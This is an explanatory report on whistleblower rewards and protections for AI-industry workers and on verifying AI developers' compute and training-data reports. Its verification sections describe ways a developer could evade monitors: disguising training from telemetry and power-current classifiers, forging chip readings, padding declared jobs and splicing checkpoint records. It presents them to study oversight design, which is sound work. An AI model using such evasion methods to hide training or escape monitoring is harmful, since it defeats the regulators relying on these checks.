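She would also get nothing if the company couldn't pay. In fiscal 2025 a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff and identified key witnesses, but received no money because the agency had not collected any.

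Now suppose the furniture maker billed the army $4 million for desks it never delivered. Under the False Claims Act it would owe $12 million, before penalties. The accountant would receive $1.8 million to $3 million if the government took over the case, and $3 million to $3.6 million if she won it alone. The larger share compensates her for the added risk of suing alone, which can take years and end in a loss.

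### What the SEC has paid

The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). Nearly a third of that was a single award in April. *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that this award was more than $50 million, for a tip about misleading disclosures to investors.

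The table combines the SEC's report for 2025 with National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) and Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024).

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the same two people | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | $60 million |
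| 2026 | About 26,000 | – | $158 million |

Awards may soon fall again. They usually come some years after the tip, so the 2026 total mostly reflects older cases. The SEC (2026) reports that it obtained orders for $1.095 billion that year, but a separate case had already satisfied $235 million of this. Even if the agency collected the remaining $860 million and a whistleblower had helped with every case, the resulting awards would total $86 million to $258 million. Many cases involve no whistleblower, so the actual total should be much lower.

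### Do bounties bring more fraud to light?

The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the detected cases, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

In health care, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health-care companies get much of their money from the government, so their employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. The SEC's present programme did not exist at that time, and employees who exposed false accounts in other industries could rarely expect payment.

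The gap is large, but bounties may not explain all of it. A hospital's billing clerk can compare a patient's file with the bill, while few employees of a manufacturer see enough of its accounts to recognise fraud. Health-care employees might therefore expose more fraud even without a reward.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) deals with this problem by using court rulings that changed what whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act but not what employees could see at work. When the expected reward was higher, whistleblowers filed more suits. The government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

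This is the best evidence that payment itself matters, but it is based on the number of lawsuits rather than the number of false records. A defendant may settle a doubtful case to avoid the cost of a trial, so a settlement does not prove that a record was false.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) found that enforcement cases with a whistleblower ended in larger penalties for the company and its employees, and in longer prison sentences. An insider can show investigators which documents to ask for and who knew about them. But people may also be more willing to risk their careers to report a serious fraud than a small one, in which case the penalties would have been larger anyway. The comparison also includes whistleblowers who had no prospect of a bounty, so it is better evidence of the value of inside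 information than of the value of paying for it.

### Objections to paying

Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. Excluding their tips, the SEC received roughly 11,400 in 2023, 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, so tips have grown recently, but by much less than in the headline figures. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers see artificial intelligence driving a surge of tips, so the number may rise further.

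Weak tips take up SEC staff time but earn no award. In fiscal 2025 the agency refused awards to 275 people and granted them to 48. It also barred five people from the programme, which it can do to anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that stronger rewards in health care led to more frivolous suits, although filing a suit, which requires a lawyer, is harder than submitting a tip through a web form.

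In its report for fiscal 2021, the SEC said that roughly three-quarters of the employees who had won whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally or knew that their superiors were aware of it. This suggests that most employees don't save a problem for the government when the company could have fixed it quickly, which is what managers worry about. But the figure covers only successful claims. It leaves out employees who went straight to the SEC and won nothing, and those who had no reason to go to the SEC because their companies listened to them.

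On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department began offering $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about health-care and benefits fraud, payable when prosecutors bring charges. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Fraud Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Fast-Track Payments* (2026), more employees are likely to go directly to prosecutors as a result. The vehicle-safety programme normally requires employees to report internally first, which avoids this but also warns the people who may have falsified the records.

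An employee may get a bigger award by waiting to report, because a fraud that continues for another year may produce larger sanctions. Suppose the SEC would collect $10 million if the employee reported today and $20 million if they reported in a year. If the award is 30 percent of the amount collected, waiting would raise it from $3 million to $6 million. Waiting then pays on average if the chance that someone else reports first is below one half. If the SEC responds to the delay by cutting the share to 20 percent, waiting pays only if that chance is below one quarter, and if it cuts the share to 10 percent, waiting never pays.

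In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight whistleblower awards because of unreasonable delay in reporting. The reductions show that some whistleblowers wait too long, but not that they wait out of greed, because people also hesitate when they fear losing their jobs. The False Claims Act discourages waiting in a different way, by rewarding only the first person to file.

**Paying people who took part.** The SEC reduced four awards in the same year because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. The Justice Department's new programme is stricter. It generally excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated", but can make an exception for someone plainly among the least culpable, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026).

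Banning awards to everyone who helped falsify a record would be a mistake, because the analyst who changed a result on a manager's orders may be the only other person who knows the original figure. A smaller award still gives the analyst an incentive to report the change, and managers who know this have a reason not to order one.

### The challenge to private suits

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that private suits under the False Claims Act were unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused several companies of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme. The government declined to take over the case, and she pursued it herself for five more years. The judge reasoned that anyone who wields that much government power is an officer of the United States, and that Zafirov had not been appointed as the Constitution requires.

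The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026) explains that the court did not consider Zafirov an officer because she held no continuing position. Her role lasted for one case, and she would receive a single payment only if she won.

Private suits can continue for now, but the decision settles only the question of appointment. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that the trial court must now consider whether such suits take away the president's own power to execute the laws. Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* (2026) reports that similar arguments are before another appeals court, the Third Circuit, and that several Supreme Court justices have signalled interest in the question.

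The government's power to end a private suit probably helps defend the law, since it leaves the executive in control, but it also limits what whistleblowers can expose. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She sued, alleging that data had been fabricated or manipulated. The government first let her proceed alone, then asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies. On 13 November 2026 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld the dismissal, although no trial had tested her allegations.

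Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. Ventavia had dismissed her on the day she contacted the FDA, saying she was not a "good fit". The trial court found she had not adequately alleged that she engaged in activity the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew about it. Reporting protocol violations to a regulator does not necessarily count under the Act as trying to stop fraud on the government.

### Protection without payment for AI workers

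AI laws protect some whistleblowers but don't pay them. A whistleblower can collect a bounty only if a false record also breaks another law, such as the rules against misleading investors.

| Law or programme | Whom it protects | Bounty | Would it cover a false compute or data report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | No | Only if the report breaches the Act or conceals a catastrophic danger |
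| General labour laws in California, New York and Illinois | Most employees who report a suspected breach of state or federal law | No | Only if the report breaks state or federal law |
| EU whistleblower rules | Workers who report breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | No | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees, former employees and contractors of AI companies | No | Only if the report breaks federal law or conceals a specific danger |
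| SEC programme | People who report to the SEC | 10 to 30 percent | Only if the report misled investors |
| False Claims Act | People who try to stop fraud on the government | 15 to 30 percent | Only if the developer used it to obtain federal money |

The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously and exchange encrypted messages with officials, who can then ask them which log to request. Anonymity also makes it harder for the developer to punish them. But in a team of four, an official's question to the developer may reveal who sent the tip.

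The federal bill would give AI workers a remedy for retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it through a fast-track procedure in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

These laws may give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco who reports that her employer gave the European Commission a false compute total. The false total breaks EU law, but the state laws and the federal bill mainly protect reports about breaches of American law. European protection may be of little use against an employer in California. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to federal, state or local officials to report a suspected violation, but it does not mention foreign officials. Congress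 could close much of this gap by protecting reports to any government about a false statement in a legally required AI record.

Even under a good law, an employee who is dismissed after raising a concern still has to show that the two are connected. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to settle such a dispute, and colleagues considering their own reports know this.

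### Who would know that a compute total is false?

Probably very few people at a developer could recognise a false total on their own, because the work is divided.

| Person | Knows | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer | Which chips ran, and for how long | What each job was for |
| Researcher who led the training | Which runs contributed to the model | What the company reported |
| Data engineer | Which datasets went into training | What the lawyers left out of the public summary |
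| Finance clerk | What the data centre billed | Whether idle chips explain a gap |
| Lawyer who files the notification | The reported total | Whether the logs support it |

Employees can recognise a false data summary more easily than a false compute total, because the developer publishes the summary but sends the compute notification to the Commission. A data engineer can read the summary and notice that a collection of pirated books is missing. But the researcher who led the fine-tuning may never learn that the company called that work a failed experiment.

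The company could fix this by showing each team leader the entries for that team's jobs before it files the total. It could use the list of excluded jobs in the certificate for executives. A dishonest company would then need everyone whose work it had mislabelled to stay silent. It might show the list only to a few trusted managers, so the regulator should require it to record who saw each entry.

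A whistleblower award modelled on the SEC's would also have to cover compliance staff. At many developers, the company lawyer is the only person who sees both the reported total and the objections to it. Making her wait 120 days to qualify for an award would be of little use if the company releases the model in a month.

### Equity against a bounty

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

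Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares by reporting that her employer's compute total is false, and has a 25 percent chance of winning a bounty. The bounty would have to exceed $8 million for her to come out ahead on average. At the maximum rate of 30 percent, the fine would have to exceed about $27 million. Years of waiting and the damage to her career would raise the required fine.

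A state law can't produce a bounty of that size. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, from which a whistleblower would get at most $300,000. Under the SEC's rule she would get nothing, because the sanctions have to be above $1 million. EU fines can be large enough, but the EU doesn't share them with whistleblowers.

Shares also discourage reporting even when nobody threatens to take them away. If news of a false report cuts the company's value by 10 percent, the engineer loses $200,000, and so do colleagues with similar holdings.

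Protecting the engineer's shares would cost less than paying her a bounty large enough to make up for losing them. A law could cancel any contract term that takes away equity because someone reported to a regulator. The SEC already enforces a ban on agreements that impede people from contacting it about securities law violations. It brought a record 11 cases under that rule in fiscal 2024, including settlements with seven public companies over employment, separation and other agreements. If her shares were safe, the engineer would need a bounty only for the remaining risks, such as losing her salary or never finding another job in the field.

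Bounties would probably work best on people who have little equity to lose. A data-centre technician, a contractor who labels text or a clerk who pays the cloud bills may know that a record is false without owning shares in the developer. A fixed award of $30,000, like the Justice Department's, might persuade some of them to come forward, but it would be unlikely to persuade a researcher with $2 million at stake. A programme that followed the vehicle-safety model should therefore cover workers at cloud providers and data suppliers as well as the developer's own employees and contractors.

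## What could expose a false compute or data report?

When no employee comes forward, a regulator needs evidence from a source other than the developer. West Virginia University measured Volkswagen's emissions with its own equipment, and an auditor who writes directly to a bank gets an answer that the client can't edit. Some similar evidence exists for AI, because training a large model requires thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and usually involves an outside supplier who sends bills.

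| Trace of compute | What it can show | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the architecture and hardware estimates | The developer's inputs fit together | Developer | The developer supplies the inputs to both |
| Cloud bills | Chip-hours the developer paid for | Cloud company | They record time, not the work done in it |
| Chip purchases | The most compute the developer's own chips could do | Chipmaker and resellers | The ceiling is far too high for a large developer |
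| Electricity use | Whether the chips were busy | Electricity supplier and data centre's owner | Cooling and other equipment also use power |
| Chip telemetry | The kind of work each chip did | Developer or cloud company | Whoever controls the software can forge it |
| Partial re-running | Whether a declared job produces the declared result | Developer has the files; verifier supplies the chips | It tests only declared jobs |

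### Bills, purchases and electricity

Comparing the developer's own two estimates is the weakest of these checks because the developer supplies both. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator make a third estimate from the energy used in training. EU providers must already record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation. That figure also comes from the developer, but an electricity supplier can confirm it.

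Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented, for how long and on what kind of network. To convert those chip-hours into operations, a verifier has to allow for utilisation between 20 and 60 percent. At the chip speed of the invented run, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 4.6 million chip-hours at 60 percent utilisation and 13.9 million at 20 percent. A model that used fewer than 4.6 million is therefore almost certainly below the threshold, and one that used more than 13.9 million is almost certainly above it. The invented run used 25 million, so it is clearly above. For totals in between, a verifier can't tell from the bill whether the model crossed the threshold. Both limits halve if the job used 8-bit numbers.

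The European Commission may struggle to get these bills. Around 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, and a developer can split its work among several cloud companies or own its data centre. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof. A developer with something to hide would not volunteer, but the Commission could start by examining the logs of developers that don't.

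Chip purchases set an upper limit on what a developer could have trained on its own hardware. Meta has announced buying 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In a year at 40 percent utilisation, these could perform about 4.4×10²⁷ operations, 440 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵, so the purchase doesn't help check the compute reported for any one model. Purchase records are more useful for showing that a small firm stayed below the threshold. A firm with 500 such chips and no rented ones would need about 19 months to reach it at the same utilisation, and large training runs usually last two to four months.

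Electricity can help to separate busy chips from idle ones. Suppose each chip in the invented run, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.2 kilowatts. The run would have used:

16,000 × 1.2 × 1,560 ≈ 30 million kilowatt-hours

In an earlier example, the data centre's owner billed for 2.5 million chip-hours that were missing from the developer's logs. Those chips would have added 3 million kilowatt-hours if they were working, but might have added 1 million if they were idle. The verifier would have to tell a total of 33 million kilowatt-hours from 31 million, and a hot month could make as big a difference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the more equipment a meter covers, the more the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Metering the chips alone would be more precise but would take thousands of meters.

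### Recognising training from the chips

Data from the chips themselves can help show what they were doing, which bills and meter readings don't. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When the researchers disguised training in ways the classifier had not seen, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases.

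The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of jobs that were not training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are hidden training. The classifier would probably catch all ten but would also flag about 300 other jobs, so only about one alarm in 30 would be correct. Officials would need a quick second check, such as looking up each flagged job in the register.

Telemetry has a more basic weakness when the developer runs its own chips, because the developer's software reads the numbers and could invent them or replay a recording of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They used only the current to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work, with 97 percent accuracy. They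 also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Their classifier caught the hardest one 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 during permitted work only, then flagged anything that looked different. This method caught at least 99.9 percent of five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 16,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

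The method can also fail without the verifier noticing. If the developer secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor may later accept training as normal. A verifier can guard against this by running some known training to see whether the monitor flags it, but Kimpson found a case where the monitor passed that test and still missed hidden training.

Probes on every chip would be expensive. External meters are more accurate than a chip's own power readings but don't scale easily to large clusters, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026). One meter for a whole building would be much cheaper. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) objected that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study had measured their false-alarm rate.

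Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured how often a building's power readings reveal AI training. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small tests, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

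These results are promising, but the power readings came from a simulation, not a real data centre. Other workloads with a similar rhythm also trigger the alarm, so the objection about climate simulation may still hold for some programs.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the chip-hours a developer had with those it can explain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of its work, a verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few hours remain for a forbidden training run.

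Suppose the developer of the invented run has 16,000 chips and accounts for their use over a 90-day quarter. Their capacity is 16,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours, or about 34.6 million chip-hours.

| Declared use | Chip-hours | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented training run | 25.0 million | Re-running parts of it |
| Answering customers' requests | 6.5 million | Re-running a sample of requests |
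| Experiments | 1.5 million | Job register and saved results |
| Idle or under repair | 1.0 million | Electricity readings |
| Unexplained | 0.6 million | – |

At the speed of the main run, the unexplained hours would allow about 9×10²³ FLOP. That would not change the invented model's duties, but it could raise another model's total from 9.5×10²⁴ to just over 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer could hide much more inside a declared job. If good engineers could have reached 50 percent utilisation, the invented run needed only 20 million chip-hours. The developer could have reported 25 million and used the other 5 million for about 9×10²⁴ FLOP of secret training. An honest developer that only managed 40 percent would have the same accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best realistic utilisation for each job, helping developers reach it, and checking whether the pattern of power use fits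 the declared job.

A verifier could try to estimate the number of operations by multiplying the energy the chips used by the operations they perform per unit of energy. But operations per unit of energy vary with the job, the number format and the temperature. Recomputation also makes the result harder to interpret, because chips use energy on repeated calculations that EU rules let providers leave out of their reported compute.

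Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier estimates that the chips performed 1.5×10²⁵ operations. Normal training takes six operations per parameter per token, two of them in the forward pass. If the chips recompute the forward pass once for every token, the total rises from six to eight, which would explain 1.33×10²⁵ of the operations. The remaining 1.7×10²⁴ might come from more recomputation, work lost in crashes, or training that the developer left out.

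Baker and colleagues propose capping the ratio of performed to declared operations. Banning recomputation altogether would simplify the accounts but make training substantially less efficient. Measuring the ratio by rerunning a small part of the job may be better.

### Re-running part of a job

During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. To test a declared run, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random and loads the earlier one onto trusted chips. It then runs the developer's code on the data listed for the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The result may differ slightly from that checkpoint, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of a false record.

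If the invented run has 1,000 such stretches, re-running ten takes about 250,000 chip-hours, or roughly ten days on 1,000 chips, and costs $500,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The verifier can count the operations in those ten stretches, with and without recomputation, and multiply by 100 to check the declared total.

Checking stretches at random is less useful against a developer that joins records from two different runs, because only the stretch at the join would be false. Ten random picks would include it 1 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every stretch. One such test relies on a model's tendency to remember the data it has just trained on, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint remembers the data reported just before it. A developer could also pad a declared job with useless calculations to explain extra chip-hours.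 Baker and colleagues consider this one of the harder tricks to detect, and only limited experiments have tested the defences.

Re-running also requires the developer to expose its model, data and code. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order". They are considering rival governments, and a company and its regulator may find it easier to agree on a site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. Together, these processors could certify that a model took less than a stated amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. This would need new hardware, and early versions might be less secure.

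All these checks start from a declared job or a known cluster, so they can miss a run on chips the regulator doesn't know about. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and using chip sales and satellite images to map large clusters. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips, since a developer might spread a secret run across many small data centres. Officials can also start from a finished model and ask questions if it performs far better than its reported compute would suggest, though better training methods or distillation could explain the difference.

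### Testing a training-data summary

A dataset leaves far less physical evidence than computation does. The invented run draws about 19 megawatts, but its 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, would fill only 60 terabytes, or a few hard disks. Outside evidence about data therefore has to come mostly from the people who own the texts or from the finished model.

**Licences.** A publisher that sells its archive to a developer keeps a copy of the contract and a record of what it delivered. An auditor can write to the publisher directly, as financial auditors do with banks. To test whether the developer's summary is complete, the auditor would start with publishers' customer lists and look for each deal in the summary. Licences are probably the most reliable outside source, but they cover only data that somebody sold, and a contract doesn't prove that the developer trained on the material.

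**Crawler logs.** Developers also collect text with crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy pages. A website's server can log the time of each visit, the visitor's network address and the name the crawler gives. If the address belongs to the developer, that is good evidence that the developer collected the page. The name alone is much weaker evidence, because anyone can use it. Even if the developer collected the page, it may have discarded it before training. If the log shows no visit, the developer may still have obtained the page from someone else's collection.

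**Tests on the model.** If a model can reproduce several pages of a novel, its training data almost certainly included that text, though it may have come from another website that had copied it. Most texts are harder to test, because a large model may have been trained on them only once or twice. A tester can compare how well the model predicts a text with how well it predicts similar texts that can't have been in its training data. For a single text, the result is usually weak evidence, partly because a fair comparison is hard to find.

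The test is much stronger when applied to a whole collection of texts. Suppose it flags 30 percent of the texts a developer used and 10 percent of those it didn't. One flagged article might be a false alarm. But if a newspaper tests 10,000 articles and gets 3,000 flags instead of the roughly 1,000 expected from false alarms alone, chance is not a plausible explanation. The newspaper still needs an accurate false-alarm rate, which it could estimate from unpublished drafts of similar articles.

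A publisher could also prepare a test in advance by generating 1,000 random sentences, publishing one and keeping the rest secret. A later model that had not trained on the published sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others. A negative result would not clear the developer, however, because the model may have trained on the sentence and learned nothing from it.

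Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor with access to the dataset pick passages at random and ask the developer to prove where each came from, for example with confirmation from the supplier. The auditor can also compare word frequencies with those expected from the listed sources. A developer could hand over a copy without the pirated books. Re-running parts of the training might expose this, because the parts that used the books would no longer reproduce the saved checkpoints. If the books were a tiny share of the text, though, the difference might be too small to notice.

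### Why the older regimes had it easier

A total in FLOP depends on which operations the law counts, whereas a ton of sulphur dioxide is the same whichever power plant emits it. The EU leaves recomputation out of its count, and Illinois doesn't mention it. Carbon totals also depend on such choices, as California's treatment of wildfires shows. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking for chip-hours as well as FLOP. Cloud companies already bill in chip-hours, so a verifier can confirm that number without deciding what counts as training.

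A finished training run can't be measured again the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat could remeasure a chimney. Past emissions can't be remeasured either, which is why EPA makes power plants test their monitors so often. If a developer saves its checkpoints, data and code, a verifier can repeat part of a past training run almost exactly. The law would have to require developers to keep these files, since a dishonest one could otherwise delete them.

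Older regimes also have many more firms to compare. Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants in their experiment, and Dyck and colleagues compared more than 2,700 companies. Nobody could run a similar study on half a dozen leading AI developers. But a regulator with so few firms can examine every one each year, which the FDA can't do with its thousands of drug plants. Each developer runs thousands of jobs, so a verifier can compare a suspicious job with others on the same chips.

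AI also changes faster than power plants. The US rules for monitoring chimneys date from 1993, while a classifier for chip telemetry may need updating with each new generation of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier stayed above 90 percent accurate when they trained it on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, but its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 percent when they trained it on consumer chips.

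Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold. This is less of a problem for a compute total, because the amount used in a finished run doesn't change, although later fine-tuning adds to the total. Bills and electricity readings should stay useful when training methods change, as long as training still takes large numbers of chips.
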